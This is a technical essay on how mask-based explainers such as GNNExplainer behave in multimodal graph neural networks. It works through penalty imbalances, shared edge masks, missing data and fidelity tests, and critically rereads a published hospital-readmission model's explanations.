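Averaging within each mask gives the two modalities equal total weight in the penalty, while the penalties in the other two rows give every feature equal weight. No penalty can do both when the modalities have different numbers of features, unless the analyst weights the features by hand.

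Suppose a feature lowers the prediction loss by 0.0015 for each unit of its score. In the record mask, the penalty of 0.0024 is larger than this, so the score falls toward 0.27 over the default 100 steps. In the image mask, the penalty is 0.00098, so the score of a feature with the same influence rises toward 0.73. Anyone who counts the high scores in each modality will conclude that the model relied mostly on the X-ray.

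Adam's rescaling hides much of the imbalance, because a weak penalty lowers an irrelevant feature's score about as fast as a strong penalty does. Two examples in DGL's documentation are consistent with this. In the one that uses the Cora dataset, which has 1,433 features per node, the printed feature scores run from 0.26 to 0.30. In the other, which has seven features, they run from 0.24 to 0.30, even though the penalty on each feature is about 200 times stronger.

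The imbalance therefore matters mainly for features whose effect on the prediction is about as large as the penalty. There could be many of these, since more than a thousand features contribute to one prediction. To check this, one can multiply the image penalties by 2.5 and run the explainer again. If the balance between the modalities shifts, the original balance was partly a result of the settings.

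A summed penalty, as in DIG, can instead far outweigh the prediction loss. If 1,439 features all score 0.5, the penalty at the default weight of 1 adds 720 to the loss, while the prediction loss for a risk of 50% is only 0.69. Nearly every score will therefore fall, whatever the feature's effect on the prediction, unless the analyst greatly lowers the weight. DIG's documentation calls its feature mask "Not recommended" but gives no reason.

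### Shared or separate edge masks

When both subnetworks use the same links, as in the readmission model, one edge mask can serve both. The explainer then scales each link by the same amount in the records and image subnetworks. A shared mask suits the question of whether a neighbour mattered at all, because removing a neighbour from the graph would remove the neighbour's records and X-rays together.

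A shared mask can't show that a link has opposite effects in the two subnetworks. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shared score is the sum of the gradients from the two subnetworks. If strengthening the link to Ben raises the log-probability of Ana's predicted class at a rate of 0.4 through the records and lowers it at a rate of 0.3 through the X-rays, the gradient for the shared score is only the difference, 0.1.

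The result depends on the size penalty. If the penalty is 0.2 per link, the shared score falls and the link looks unimportant, even though it strongly moved the prediction in both subnetworks. With separate masks, the score in the records subnetwork would rise, since 0.4 is more than 0.2, and the score in the image subnetwork would fall. With PyTorch Geometric's default penalty of 0.005, the shared score rises at nearly full speed because of Adam's rescaling, and the link looks like any other helpful one. The shared score doesn't show the conflict under either penalty.

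However, separate masks double the number of scores, and the size penalty counts a link twice if it matters in both subnetworks. They also allow combinations that never occurred in training, such as a neighbour who contributes lab results but no X-ray. An analyst who suspects a conflict could learn the shared mask first and then compute the two gradients separately for the few links that matter most.

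Separate masks make more sense when the links themselves differ. *MVMGNN* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds two graphs over the same 104 brain regions from each MRI scan, one joining regions that lie close together and the other joining regions with similar features. Each graph has its own feature mask and edge mask, because physical closeness and tissue similarity are different reasons for two regions to exchange information.

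Software usually stores an undirected link as two directed ones, each with its own score. *CGMega*, a model that identifies cancer genes, keeps the two scores equal. This makes sense for two proteins that bind each other, but in a patient graph it would hide whether Ben's data went to Ana or Ana's went to Ben.

In DGL, splitting the links by type also widens the spread of the random starting values, because each type connects fewer nodes than the whole graph. For a type with only two nodes, the raw values start with a standard deviation of 1.4, and 100 steps can move them by only about 1. In the documentation's example, one link ends with a score of 0.06 and another with 0.92. The first must have started below about 0.15 and the second above about 0.80, so the difference between them comes mostly from the random starting values. A patient with a single X-ray node would have the same problem.

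### What each score covers

The analyst has to decide whether days share feature scores, as well as whether nodes do. Tang and colleagues tried windows of 3 to 15 days. With 415 record features, scoring each day of a ten-day window separately would require 4,150 scores for one patient. A single creatinine score shared across the ten days is easier to learn, but it can't show whether the first result or the last one mattered.

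A compromise is to learn one score per feature and one per day, 425 in total, and multiply them. But if creatinine mattered only on day 3 and sodium only on day 7, the mask can't keep both without also keeping creatinine on day 7 and sodium on day 3.

Multiplying scores also makes each one harder to interpret. *Bridging Accuracy and Explainability in EEG-based Graph Attention Network for Depression Detection* (2025) masks the links, nodes and features of a graph of brain recordings, and adjusts each node's features with both a node score and a feature score. If these two scores are multiplied, a node score of 0.9 and a feature score of 0.3 change a node's value for that feature exactly as much as 0.3 and 0.9 would, so distinguishing the two cases requires looking at other nodes and features.

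Some designs score only nodes, not links. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) does this for graphs of cells, because a pathologist can interpret a cell more easily than a link drawn by a rule of thumb. *Prior knowledge-guided multilevel graph neural network for tumor risk prediction and interpretation* does it for genes, because its graph has few links and barely differs between patients. That model gives each gene a single score covering several kinds of molecular data, so a high score shows that the gene was influential but not which kind of data was responsible, which readers of a multimodal model's explanation often want to know.

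The more entries a mask has, the less evidence there is for each score. Yao and colleagues' feature mask has 104 × 113 = 11,752 entries for each graph, but they learn it from all the training scans, as part of the model. If an explainer fitted that many scores to one patient's prediction, a huge number of different masks would give nearly the same loss.

### Raw inputs or learned embeddings

Many multimodal models use another network to convert an image or a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, before the graph part begins. Masking the embedding takes little compute because the explainer doesn't have to rerun that network at every step. But a radiologist can't use a high score on the 517th number, because that number has no clinical name.

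The individual numbers in an embedding may have no meaning on their own. Suppose an X-ray's embedding is (3, 0) and the next layer multiplies it by weights of (1, 0), which gives 3. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees turns them into (2.12, 2.12) and (0.71, 0.71), and the output is still 3. A mask on the original embedding marks only the first number as important, while a mask on the rotated one marks both as equally important. The two models make identical predictions, so their explanations differ only because of the choice of axes.

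One solution is to score named units, such as genes. *DNA Language Model and Interpretable Graph Neural Network Identify Genes and Pathways* (2024) represents each of 138 genes by an embedding of the patient's own DNA sequence, and scores whole genes. An X-ray could likewise have one score for its entire embedding. Finding out which part of the lung mattered requires masking regions of the image before it enters the image network. The image network must then run in full at each step, and half-faded patches are unlike any X-ray in the training data.

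Categorical inputs need similar care. Tang and colleagues record each lab test as normal or abnormal and turn that label into one to three learned numbers. Multiplying the label by 0.5 is meaningless, so the mask has to act on the learned numbers, preferably with one score for all the numbers that represent a test. Moving these numbers toward the ones for "normal" would give a clearer comparison than moving them toward zero, because zeros don't stand for "normal" and may not correspond to any test result.

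A mask can also explain an embedding. Burger, Rätsch and Kuznetsova (2023), in *Multi-modal Graph Learning over UMLS Knowledge Graphs*, trained a GNN on a large graph of medical concepts and used GNNExplainer to find which links shape its embedding of septic shock. Their loss compares the embedding from the masked graph with the original embedding, whereas the usual loss compares predictions. They then applied a threshold to the mask, which reduced a neighbourhood of 9,932 concepts to 23. The result explains how the model represents septic shock, but it doesn't explain any patient's predicted risk, because the embedding is the same for every patient.

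### Missing and padded data

Many patients have no X-ray, and models often fill the gap with zeros. PyTorch Geometric then gives the X-ray features a score of 0, as it does for any feature already at its baseline, and leaves them out of the penalty average. DGL has no such rule, so the penalties alone push the score down to about 0.27. Neither score distinguishes a missing X-ray from one that the model ignored, so a chart should mark the modality as missing.

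The exclusion rule also changes the penalty on the remaining features. If 115 of a patient's 415 record features are zero and each feature has its own score for that patient, PyTorch Geometric averages over the other 300, so each gets a penalty of 1/300. Each nonzero feature is therefore penalized more heavily in patients with sparse records.

A feature mask shared across patients can give high scores to data that a patient doesn't have. If Ana has no X-ray but Ben does, and the model passes his image features to her, the X-ray features can score highly in Ana's explanation. These scores correctly describe the computation, but a doctor would probably assume they refer to a scan of Ana's own chest.

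Some models replace missing inputs with an average or a learned "missing" value. The mask then acts on this filled-in value, and a high score can mean that the model responded to the fact that the input was missing. That fact can be informative, since doctors order fewer X-rays for patients who seem well.

A baseline of zero has an advantage if the training data used zeros for missing X-rays, because hiding the whole X-ray then produces the kind of input the model was trained on for patients without one. This applies only to a hard mask over the entire modality, since fading the X-ray to half strength gives an input that no patient had.

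When a stay is shorter than the window, Tang and colleagues pad it by repeating the last available day. With a five-day window, a two-day stay becomes one copy of the first day and four copies of the second. If each copy has its own score, hiding one of the four may barely change the prediction, so the second day can look unimportant even if the prediction depended on it. Giving all four copies the same score fixes this.

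### One mask for many patients

Learning one mask from a group of patients bases each score on more data. This requires every patient's graph to have the same nodes, as brain and gene graphs usually do. The mask shows what the model relies on across the group, but it can't explain why one patient's risk is high.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *BrainNNExplainer*, learned a single edge mask for everyone in a dataset, on the assumption that people with the same disease share patterns of brain connection. They used functional MRI, so the mask covers only one modality. They first trained the model, then froze it and learned the mask over all the training graphs, and finally retrained the model on the masked graphs. The mask therefore explains the model from before retraining, which no longer makes the predictions.

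They report that retraining improved accuracy from 74.29% to 77.14% for HIV and from 71.11% to 75.56% for bipolar disorder. The datasets have only 70 and 97 people. A tenth of the HIV dataset is 7 people, so five runs give 35 test predictions, and the two accuracies match 26 and 27 correct answers. The bipolar accuracies match 32 and 34 correct answers out of 45. Gains of one correct answer for HIV and two for bipolar disorder are weak evidence that the mask found the right connections.

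Cui and colleagues also compare the masked graph of a patient with HIV to that of a healthy person, and find fewer connections within the patient's default mode network, a group of regions that are active at rest. The same mask is applied to both graphs, so it affects only which differences stay visible, and the differences themselves come from each person's own brain connections.

GNN-SubNet, by Pfeifer and colleagues, applies the same idea to graphs of genes with several kinds of molecular data. *Machine Learning Methods for Cancer Classification Using Gene Expression Data* (2023) describes it as a way to find disease subnetworks through explanations of the whole model. GNN-SubNet changes GNNExplainer only slightly. According to *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025), explainers in this family sample over the input space while learning one mask over the nodes, so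 a gene keeps a high score only if it helps across many inputs.

The alternative is to explain each patient separately and average the scores. The DNA study did this for 120 cases and 172 controls, then searched for the group of genes with the highest average score and found a group of ten. Averaging can hide a gene that matters in only a few patients. If a gene scores 0.73 in a tenth of patients and 0.27 in the rest, its average is 0.32, close to that of a gene that matters in no patient. A model-wide mask has the same weakness, but separate explanations let the analyst see how the scores vary between patients. The DNA study also averaged cases and controls together, which mixes evidence for disease with evidence for health. The depression study kept the two groups separate.

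*A Self-guided Multimodal Approach to Enhancing Graph Representation Learning for Alzheimer's Diseases* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024) uses masks to combine brain scans with medical literature. The model links each patient's brain graph to 20,108 titles and abstracts about Alzheimer's disease. A data mask scores the connections between brain regions, and a knowledge mask scores the abstracts. The model learns both masks together, with one pair for men and another for women.

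The loss has two prediction terms, one for agreement with the model's original prediction and one for agreement with the true diagnosis. When the model is wrong about a patient, these terms conflict, so the masks are optimized partly to explain the model's prediction and partly to correct it.

Their penalties are averages within each mask, so the imbalance from the readmission example appears here too. In the dataset with 85 brain regions, the data mask has 85 × 85 = 7,225 entries, and the penalty on each abstract is about 2.8 times weaker than on each brain connection. In the dataset with 132 regions, it is only 1.15 times weaker, so comparing the two masks' scores across datasets would be risky.

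The model's weak performance is another reason for caution. On the larger dataset, 660 of 815 people are healthy, so labelling everyone healthy would be 81% accurate. The version based on a graph convolutional network, a standard GNN, reached 74% accuracy after fine-tuning with the masks, and its AUROC was 0.54 on one type of scan and 0.58 on the other. When Wang and colleagues kept a random 1% of the abstracts, the AUROC of the version without fine-tuning went from 0.52 to 0.54 on the first type of scan and from 0.58 to 0.56 on the second. If about 200 random abstracts work nearly as well as 20,000, a high score on one abstract is unlikely to mean that the prediction depended on it.

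### Six masks in NuGraph2

The clearest report of joint masks failing comes from particle physics. NuGraph2 is a GNN that identifies particles from the electrical signals they leave in a neutrino detector. The detector records each event from three angles, and each view becomes a graph. An extra layer of nodes connects the three views, much as a fusion layer connects modalities. In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) learned six edge masks together, one for each view and one for each view's links to the connecting layer.

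Two tests measured whether the masks were sufficient and necessary. The model's output should drop by close to 0 when it receives only the explanation, and by close to 1 when it receives everything else. For a badly misclassified event, the drops were 0.960 and 0.962 respectively, so the explanation was necessary but far from sufficient. The edge scores were also almost uniform, so they didn't show which edges mattered. Restricting the target to one type of particle, or to only the correct or incorrect classifications, barely changed the figures.

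Voetberg and colleagues conclude that the optimisation couldn't reach satisfactory minima and suspect that the graph has too many redundant links. They found some support for this when they limited the number of links per node and the model performed as well as before.

Redundancy doesn't fully explain the two test results, though. If many links were interchangeable, removing a few should do little harm, and the second figure should be low. The uniform scores suggest another cause. If every link scores about 0.5, the explanation and what remains after removing it are both the whole graph at half strength. Both tests would then run the model on nearly the same input and give nearly the same result. A drop of 0.96 could mean only that the model fails on half-strength graphs, which it never saw in training.

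GNNExplainer's default settings already keep many scores near the middle of their range, so an analyst who gets a similar result should try more optimization steps and a hard threshold before attributing it to the graph. Fitting the six masks one at a time, with the other five fixed at full strength, would also show whether learning them together causes the problem.

Even successful masks still have to be compared with one another. *KG-bench*, a 2026 benchmark for finding new uses for existing drugs, summarises GNNExplainer's scores by node type and adds 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 resamples of its drug–disease pairs. The same approach would work for modalities. The intervals show how much the average varies with the choice of cases, but they don't account for a bias that affects every case, such as a weaker penalty on the larger modality.

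## Reading the scores: a hospital readmission model

Tang and colleagues published masks for four patients, along with experiments on how well their readmission model does with less data. The masks seem to show that the model relied mostly on X-rays, drew on patients with the same diseases, and used features that fit each patient's illness. Readers can check these three interpretations against the experiments, and none is secure.

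### The data and the model

Tang and colleagues started with 44,936 hospital admissions from 2019 and kept the 9,958 that lasted at least 48 hours, included at least two chest X-rays and met criteria for admission type and discharge. They counted 2,675 of these (27%) as readmitted within 30 days. Their second dataset has 14,532 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, with a readmission rate of 18%. In both datasets, patients who died in hospital also count as readmitted.

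They trained a separate model on each dataset because the two record different variables. The AUROCs of 0.788 and 0.791 are therefore evidence that the design works at both hospitals, but not that a model trained at one would work at the other.

Each node in the graph is one admission, so a patient who came in twice appears twice. To link admissions, Tang and colleagues compute a distance $d$ between two records and turn it into a weight,

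$$W=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the distances. Two admissions that match exactly get a weight of 1, two that are $\sigma$ apart get 0.37, and two that are $2\sigma$ apart get 0.02. Only the heaviest links stay in the graph, up to a percentage that the researchers tuned. The distance in the main dataset compares the procedures that patients had. In MIMIC-IV it compares age, gender and ethnicity.

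Each subnetwork reads a stay in steps, with one day of records or one X-ray per step, and keeps a running memory $H$ for each admission:

$$H^{(t)}=u^{(t)}\odot H^{(t-1)}+\big(1-u^{(t)}\big)\odot C^{(t)}$$

Here $C$ is the proposed new memory, and $u$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory stays. This is a gated recurrent unit, a standard network for sequences, except that graph layers compute $u$ and $C$ from the features and memories of both the admission and its neighbours.

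That change affects how to read the edge mask. A one-layer network normally uses data from only one link away, but here the graph layer runs again at every step, on memories that already contain neighbours' data. After three steps, the shortest window that Tang and colleagues tried, a prediction can depend on admissions at least three links away. Their figures show scores only for direct neighbours, so a high score on a link may partly reflect data that reached the neighbour from other admissions.

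According to Tang and colleagues' code page, the model is trained with the features of every patient, including the test patients, but not with the test patients' outcomes. A real hospital would need predictions for patients who arrive after training. The page includes instructions for testing that harder case.

### The four patients

Tang and colleagues explained one correct and one incorrect prediction of readmission, and one correct and one incorrect prediction of no readmission. They don't say how they chose these four from the thousands available.

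| | Node 1611 | Node 3370 | Node 754 | Node 2525 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Readmission | No readmission | Readmission | No readmission |
| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Age and length of stay | 39, 34 days | 54, 6 days | 70, 19 days | 41, 2 days |
| Main diagnoses | Vascular, heart and viral infectious disease | Vascular, heart, metabolic and blood coagulation disease | Brain disease | Bacterial pneumonia |
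| Top neighbour's diagnoses | Vascular and heart disease | Heart and blood coagulation disease, mitral valve stenosis | Vascular, heart, intestinal and hepatobiliary disease, cancer | Cancer |
| Diagnoses in common | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Image features in the top 100 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 93 |

Node 3370 is included partly to compare the graph model with LACE+, a risk score from 0 to 90 that hospitals already use. This patient's LACE+ score was 72, which wrongly suggested readmission. Across the 255 test admissions with a LACE+ score, the graph model had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.614 for LACE+. This supports the model's accuracy but is not evidence for the masks.

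### Many image features, little gain

With about 90 image features in each top 100, a reader could easily conclude that the model works mainly from X-rays. Tang and colleagues' ablation, in which they trained each subnetwork on its own, gives the opposite impression:

| Data used in training | AUROC, main dataset | AUROC, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays only | 0.725 | 0.726 |
| Records only | 0.786 | 0.781 |
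| Both | 0.788 | 0.791 |

Adding X-rays to the records raised AUROC by 0.002 in the main dataset, so the model ranked two more pairs of patients correctly out of every thousand. On the admissions with a LACE+ score, adding X-rays lowered AUROC from 0.792 to 0.772. Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the performance comes from the records. They suggest that the X-ray features may be less informative for this outcome, and that their model may lose information by treating X-rays taken at irregular intervals as evenly spaced steps.

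The count of image features should also be compared with the count expected by chance, which depends on the length of the image vector. Tang and colleagues don't give that length, but a sister study with the same kind of image network, *Graph-based Fusion Modeling and Explanation for Disease Trajectory Prediction* (Tariq, Tang and colleagues, 2022), used vectors of 1,024 numbers. If the readmission model did too, image features make up about 71% of its inputs (1,024 out of 1,439), and a random 100 features would include about 71 of them. This estimate falls to 66% if each categorical record feature takes up three numbers.

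The masks contain more image features than that, but zeros in the record features can explain the excess. Most record features are probably zero for any one patient, since nobody has more than a few of the 243 diagnosis groups or 72 procedure groups. With a baseline of zero, features that are zero have little chance of a high score. If 100 of a patient's 415 record features are not zero, image features make up 91% of the features that can matter (1,024 out of 1,124), and 100 features picked at random from those would include about 91 image features. The real masks had 88 to 93. The weaker penalty on each image feature would push the count up further.

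The figures make it easy to miss how many of the features are image features. All the image features share one bar, which shows their average score, while each record feature has its own. The chart for node 1611 has one bar for 90 image features and ten bars for ten record features, so someone who looks only at the chart will probably think the records dominated.

### Retraining measures something else

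The ablation does not prove the masks wrong, because the two measure different things. Retraining a model without X-rays shows how much X-rays add to the information in the records, since the new model can learn to get the same information elsewhere. A mask describes a single model that is already trained and cannot adjust in this way.

Suppose heart failure shows up equally clearly in a patient's X-ray and list of medications. A model trained on both might put 90% of its weight on the X-ray and 10% on the medications. A model retrained without X-rays would put all its weight on the medications and perform just as well, so this ablation would show no loss even though the original model depended heavily on the X-ray.

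| Question | What the analyst does | Result for the readmission model |
|---|---|---|
| Do X-rays add information to the records? | Retrain without X-rays | AUROC goes from 0.788 to 0.786 |
| Does this trained model depend on X-rays? | Replace the X-rays without retraining | Not reported |
| Which features can support this one prediction? | Learn a mask | 88 to 93 of the top 100 are image features |

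There is good evidence that the top two questions can have different answers. In *VT-Bench*, Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models that combine images with tables. One task was to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays and records in the MIMIC collections. The best image-only model was 71.9% accurate and the best table-only model 69.9%, so the images were, if anything, slightly more informative.

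Jia and colleagues then took models trained on both the images and the table and replaced one input with its average over the training set. In a simple late-fusion model, replacing the images accounted for 0% of the loss in accuracy and replacing the table accounted for 100%, so the model had learned to ignore the images even though they were the slightly better source. In DAFT, another model trained on the same data, the images accounted for 24% of the loss. When the task was to predict length of stay, they accounted for 40% in the simple late-fusion design.

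So we can't tell what a particular model uses from how informative the data is or from the type of model. Jia and colleagues also found many cases in which replacing an input made the model more accurate. This offers another way to reconcile Tang and colleagues' results, because their X-rays could strongly influence individual predictions but help about as much as they hurt overall, which would leave AUROC almost unchanged.

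### A swap test

The missing result in the table above is fairly cheap to get. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, give each test case another case's data for one modality, leave everything else alone, and run the trained model again. For a case $x$ with true label $y$, their score for modality $m$ is

$$P_m(x)=\mathbb 1[f(x)=y]-\mathbb E_j\,\mathbb 1\big[f(x \text{ with } m \text{ taken from case } j)=y\big]$$

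The first term is 1 if the original prediction was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The second is the share of correct predictions after the swap, estimated from five random swaps per case. A score near 0 means the model barely used that modality, or at least that its accuracy didn't depend on it. Averaging over all cases gives a score for the whole model.

For the readmission model, this would mean shuffling the X-rays among patients and measuring how far AUROC falls from 0.788. A drop to 0.70 would support the masks and show that retraining had hidden a real dependence on the X-rays. If AUROC fell only to 0.785, an explanation made up of 90% image features would be hard to defend, though the X-rays could still change individual risk predictions without changing the ranking of patients much.

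The change in predicted risk is more useful than the change in accuracy for explaining a single patient's prediction. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 70% for a patient, and 69%, 71%, 70%, 68% and 72% when the patient's X-rays are replaced with those of five other patients. The average absolute change is 1.2 percentage points, so the X-rays hardly affected the prediction. If the five risks were 35%, 60%, 42%, 75% and 38%, the average absolute change would be 22 points.

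*SHAPE* (2022) raises two problems with swapping. First, it creates combinations that don't occur in the real data, such as a record full of heart failure treatment next to a clear chest X-ray. Swapping only between patients with similar records would reduce this. Second, swaps between patients with the same outcome and swaps between patients with different outcomes can change accuracy in opposite directions and cancel out, so *SHAPE* reports the two kinds separately. Averaging the absolute changes in risk, as in the example above, also prevents them from cancelling.

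In a patient graph, the neighbours' X-rays can also affect the prediction. Swapping only node 1611's X-rays therefore measures how much the prediction depends on that patient's own X-rays. To measure its dependence on X-rays in general, the analyst has to shuffle them across the whole graph.

Gat and colleagues' own results suggest that accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. They found that newer, more accurate models for answering questions about pictures tended to rely less on the picture than older models did.

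### Neighbours with the same diagnoses

The most important neighbour of node 1611 also has heart disease and vascular disease, and Tang and colleagues suggest that these shared diagnoses likely explain its importance. The neighbour of node 3370 also shares two diagnoses, while the neighbours in the two incorrect predictions share none. The pattern in these four predictions suggests, but does not establish, that the model is right when it finds truly similar patients and wrong when it doesn't.

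But heart disease occurs in 44% of admissions and vascular disease in 42%. If the two were independent, 68% of admissions would have at least one of them. The two correctly predicted patients have both diseases, so a neighbour is likely to share at least one of these diagnoses with them. The two incorrectly predicted patients each have a single, much rarer diagnosis, either brain disease (3.6% of admissions) or bacterial pneumonia (1.9%).

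Four admissions drawn at random from the whole dataset would therefore match the first two patients and miss the other two between 18% and 43% of the time, depending on how often heart and vascular disease occur together. The actual neighbours are even more likely to match, because the graph, which was built before the model made any prediction, links admissions with similar procedures, and people with heart disease tend to have heart procedures.

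A fair comparison would be between the top neighbour and the patient's other neighbours. If eight of node 1611's ten neighbours have heart disease, it means little that the top one does. It would mean more if the mask ranked a neighbour with heart disease first when only one of the ten had it. Rifaioglu and colleagues made this sort of comparison for their lung cancer cells and found a small effect.

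Similarity can also be a very weak condition for linking admissions. *Prediction of 30-day hospital readmission with clinical notes and EHR information* (2025) describes an earlier readmission model, DeepNote-GNN, whose graph has 6,162 admissions and 3,667,733 links. That is about 19% of all possible pairs, even though the cosine similarity threshold was 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The average admission has about 1,190 neighbours, so the mask would almost certainly highlight at least one with a matching diagnosis.

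Tang and colleagues also built the links from different types of data. In the main dataset, AUROC was 0.788 with procedures, 0.780 with medications, 0.779 with demographics, 0.771 with diagnosis codes and 0.770 with everything combined. In MIMIC-IV, it ranged from 0.775 to 0.791. They suggest the scores are similar because the sources are highly correlated and capture similar information about a patient.

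Another possibility is that it doesn't matter much who the neighbours are. The graph does seem to help, since a recurrent network without one reached an AUROC of 0.761 on the records and the version with one reached 0.786, although the two models also differ in other ways. These results don't show whether that gain depends on linking similar patients. Retraining with the same number of random links would test this directly. If AUROC stayed near 0.78, explanations based on patient similarity would be much less convincing.

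The choice of links can change the explanation even if it barely affects accuracy. Under the demographic rule, the model would be about as accurate, but node 1611's neighbours would be mostly other women of about 39, whatever their illnesses, so a doctor would see a different "most similar patient".

The figures also wrongly suggest that a neighbour's readmission counts directly towards a prediction of readmission. They show readmitted neighbours in orange and the others in grey, and Tang and colleagues explain the wrong prediction for node 754 partly by saying that the model followed the same trend as the top neighbour. But the features that pass along the links come from the neighbour's records and X-rays and do not include its outcome. If the neighbour was in the training set, its outcome helped to shape the model's weights, as did thousands of others.

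### Features that fit the illness

One of node 1611's top features is "sodium, U", the level of sodium in the urine. Tang and colleagues present it as a reflection of the patient's viral infection. That link is plausible, but not very strong. Doctors mostly use urinary sodium to investigate kidney problems or low sodium in the blood. A severe infection can lead to either, but so can heart failure, and this patient also has heart disease. Almost any lab test could be connected to at least one of the patient's three broad diagnoses.

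The preprint makes the broader claim that the top features directly reflect patients' primary diagnoses, even though the model never had those diagnoses in training. It's true that the model wasn't given the primary diagnoses themselves, which Tang and colleagues extracted from discharge notes and used only to analyse the results. But it did have 243 groups of diagnosis codes, along with procedures and medications. A patient with heart disease will usually have codes for heart disease, so it isn't surprising that some of the important features point to it.

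Every nonzero feature in a patient's record carries some information about that patient, so ten picked at random would probably also "reflect" the diagnoses to some extent. A better test would show clinicians the top ten features for some patients and ten random nonzero features for others, without telling them which is which, and ask them to guess the diagnosis. Clinicians would have to guess clearly more accurately from the top features for the scores to pass.

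Tang and colleagues report no such control, no repeated runs and no fidelity test, which would check whether the prediction changes when the highlighted evidence is removed or is the only evidence kept. They do seem to have become more cautious. They earlier wrote that the important features "directly reflect" patients' diagnoses, but in the abstract of the journal version, *Predicting 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmission Using Multimodal Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2023), they wrote that the features "may reflect" them.

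### Using the display to find errors

Tang and colleagues argue that the display may help physicians better understand the prediction when they decide about discharge, because it shows the most important features and similar patients. They also use it to look for reasons behind mistakes, which is probably where it is most useful.

The best example is node 2525, a 41-year-old woman with pneumonia and no history of chronic disease. The model wrongly predicted that she wouldn't be readmitted. The top features included normal results for sodium, creatinine, troponin and anion gap, and Tang and colleagues suggest that these reassuring results may have caused the error. That fits the method, since the mask highlights features that support the predicted class. An analyst can easily check this by changing the four results to "abnormal", running the model again and seeing whether the predicted risk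 rises.

Their account of node 754 is harder to check. They mention the patient's long stay, brain disease, mental health history and medication, and suggest that the rarity of mental health patients in the data may have contributed to the error. By their count, mental health disease appears in 844 admissions, or 8.5%, more than twice as many as brain disease. Rarity could still be the cause, but the mask provides no evidence of this because it covers one patient, not the make-up of the training data.

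Tariq and colleagues took this use further in a sister study that predicted discharge and death among patients with COVID-19. Each node in their graph is a chest X-ray, and the links come from medical history. A dashboard shows GNNExplainer's link scores beside the patient's X-ray, demographics and the procedures common among the neighbours. While reviewing errors, they noticed that routine procedures such as diagnostic radiology link many patients together but may have little predictive value. One patient had spent four weeks in hospital with several kidney procedures, but was linked to others through heart and lung procedures, which are much more common in the data.

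These observations are useful even to a reader who doesn't much trust the masks, because the display only has to suggest what to test. Anyone can remove the radiology codes from the rule that builds the links, retrain the model and see whether it improves.

In some cases, the important neighbours had the outcome that the model predicted, and Tariq and colleagues treat this as the reason for the prediction. In one case, the important neighbours mostly had the opposite outcome, and the researchers suggest that the patient's normal X-ray may explain the prediction. Either explanation could be right, but if the neighbours count as the reason when they agree with the prediction and the X-ray counts as the reason when they don't, no case can show that the link scores are wrong. Writing down what the mask implies before running the test would avoid this problem. For this patient, it would mean predicting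 that the risk rises when a typical abnormal X-ray replaces the normal one.

Two of the researchers behind the readmission model, Amara Tariq and Imon Banerjee, later reviewed the field with colleagues in *Multimodal artificial intelligence models for radiology* (2025). They write that the clinical applicability of such explanations is "still under-explored" because of their complexity. They also describe GNNExplainer as randomly sampling parts of the graph, but it learns a mask through optimisation. Since even specialists who have used the method can describe it inaccurately, busy doctors will probably need help to interpret its scores correctly.

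### From a score to a clinical claim

Even if we resolved all the technical doubts and found that urinary sodium was one of the features that most affected the model's prediction for node 1611, several conclusions a doctor might want to draw still wouldn't follow.

The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the sodium result raised or lowered the predicted risk. Tang and colleagues also recorded each lab test only as normal or abnormal, so the model can't distinguish high sodium from low sodium. Even a signed score could show only that an abnormal result raised the predicted risk. A doctor who read it as "low urinary sodium is dangerous" would be assuming that the abnormal result was low, which the model's data didn't record.

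The score also wouldn't show that sodium has anything to do with why the patient came back. Readmission depends on whether somebody has help at home, can afford medication or lives near the hospital, and a model will use any feature that happens to track these things, even if it isn't important to the disease. Medically important features also often get low scores. Heart disease may be the most serious thing wrong with a patient and still score low, because 44% of the patients in the dataset have it and it does little to separate those who return from those who don't.

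The definition of the outcome makes this worse. Deaths count as readmissions, so a feature might score highly because it predicts death. For patients who died in hospital, the model's input includes the records of their last days. A sign that doctors had begun end-of-life care would predict the "readmission" label very well but would have nothing to do with readmission. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that future work should separate the two outcomes. Until then, a high score supports at most a claim about the combined outcome of readmission or death.

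Drawing conclusions about treatment is especially risky. The patient at node 754 was taking anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people at risk of clots, so taking them may be a marker of that risk. If the feature scored highly and removing it lowered the predicted risk of readmission, that wouldn't show that stopping the drug would help. Removing it from the input shows what the model predicts for people who don't take the drug, most of whom never needed it. Finding out what would happen if this patient stopped would take a randomised trial, or at least a study designed to separate the drug's effect from the reasons for prescribing it.

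An explanation doesn't make a prediction more likely to be correct. At the threshold where the model catches 80% of readmissions, it also flags 40% of the patients who don't return. Out of 1,000 admissions, about 270 would end in readmission and 730 wouldn't. The model would flag 216 of the first group and 292 of the second, so 57% of its flags would be wrong. Tang and colleagues give this share as 40%, but that is the share of non-returning patients who are flagged. For each of the 292 patients flagged wrongly, the explainer would still produce an important neighbour and a list of top features, as it did for node 754.

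## Testing whether the masked evidence drives the prediction

Tang and colleagues reported no fidelity test for their readmission masks. The basic test needs only two more runs of the model per patient, one without the selected evidence and one with only that evidence. The results are hard to trust without controls, because heavily masked inputs look nothing like real patient data.

### Removal and retention

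Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input $G$, and let $S$ be the selected evidence. The two measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = f(G)-f(G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = f(G)-f(S)$$

The higher $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is, the more necessary the evidence, and the lower $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is, the more sufficient. Researchers usually average both over many cases.

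Suppose a model predicts readmission with a probability of 0.90. Without the selected evidence, the probability falls to 0.85, and with that evidence alone it is 0.88. $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0.05 and $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is 0.02, so the evidence is nearly sufficient but not necessary. The evidence is most likely redundant, as with Ben's flag, because the rest of the record supports the same prediction.

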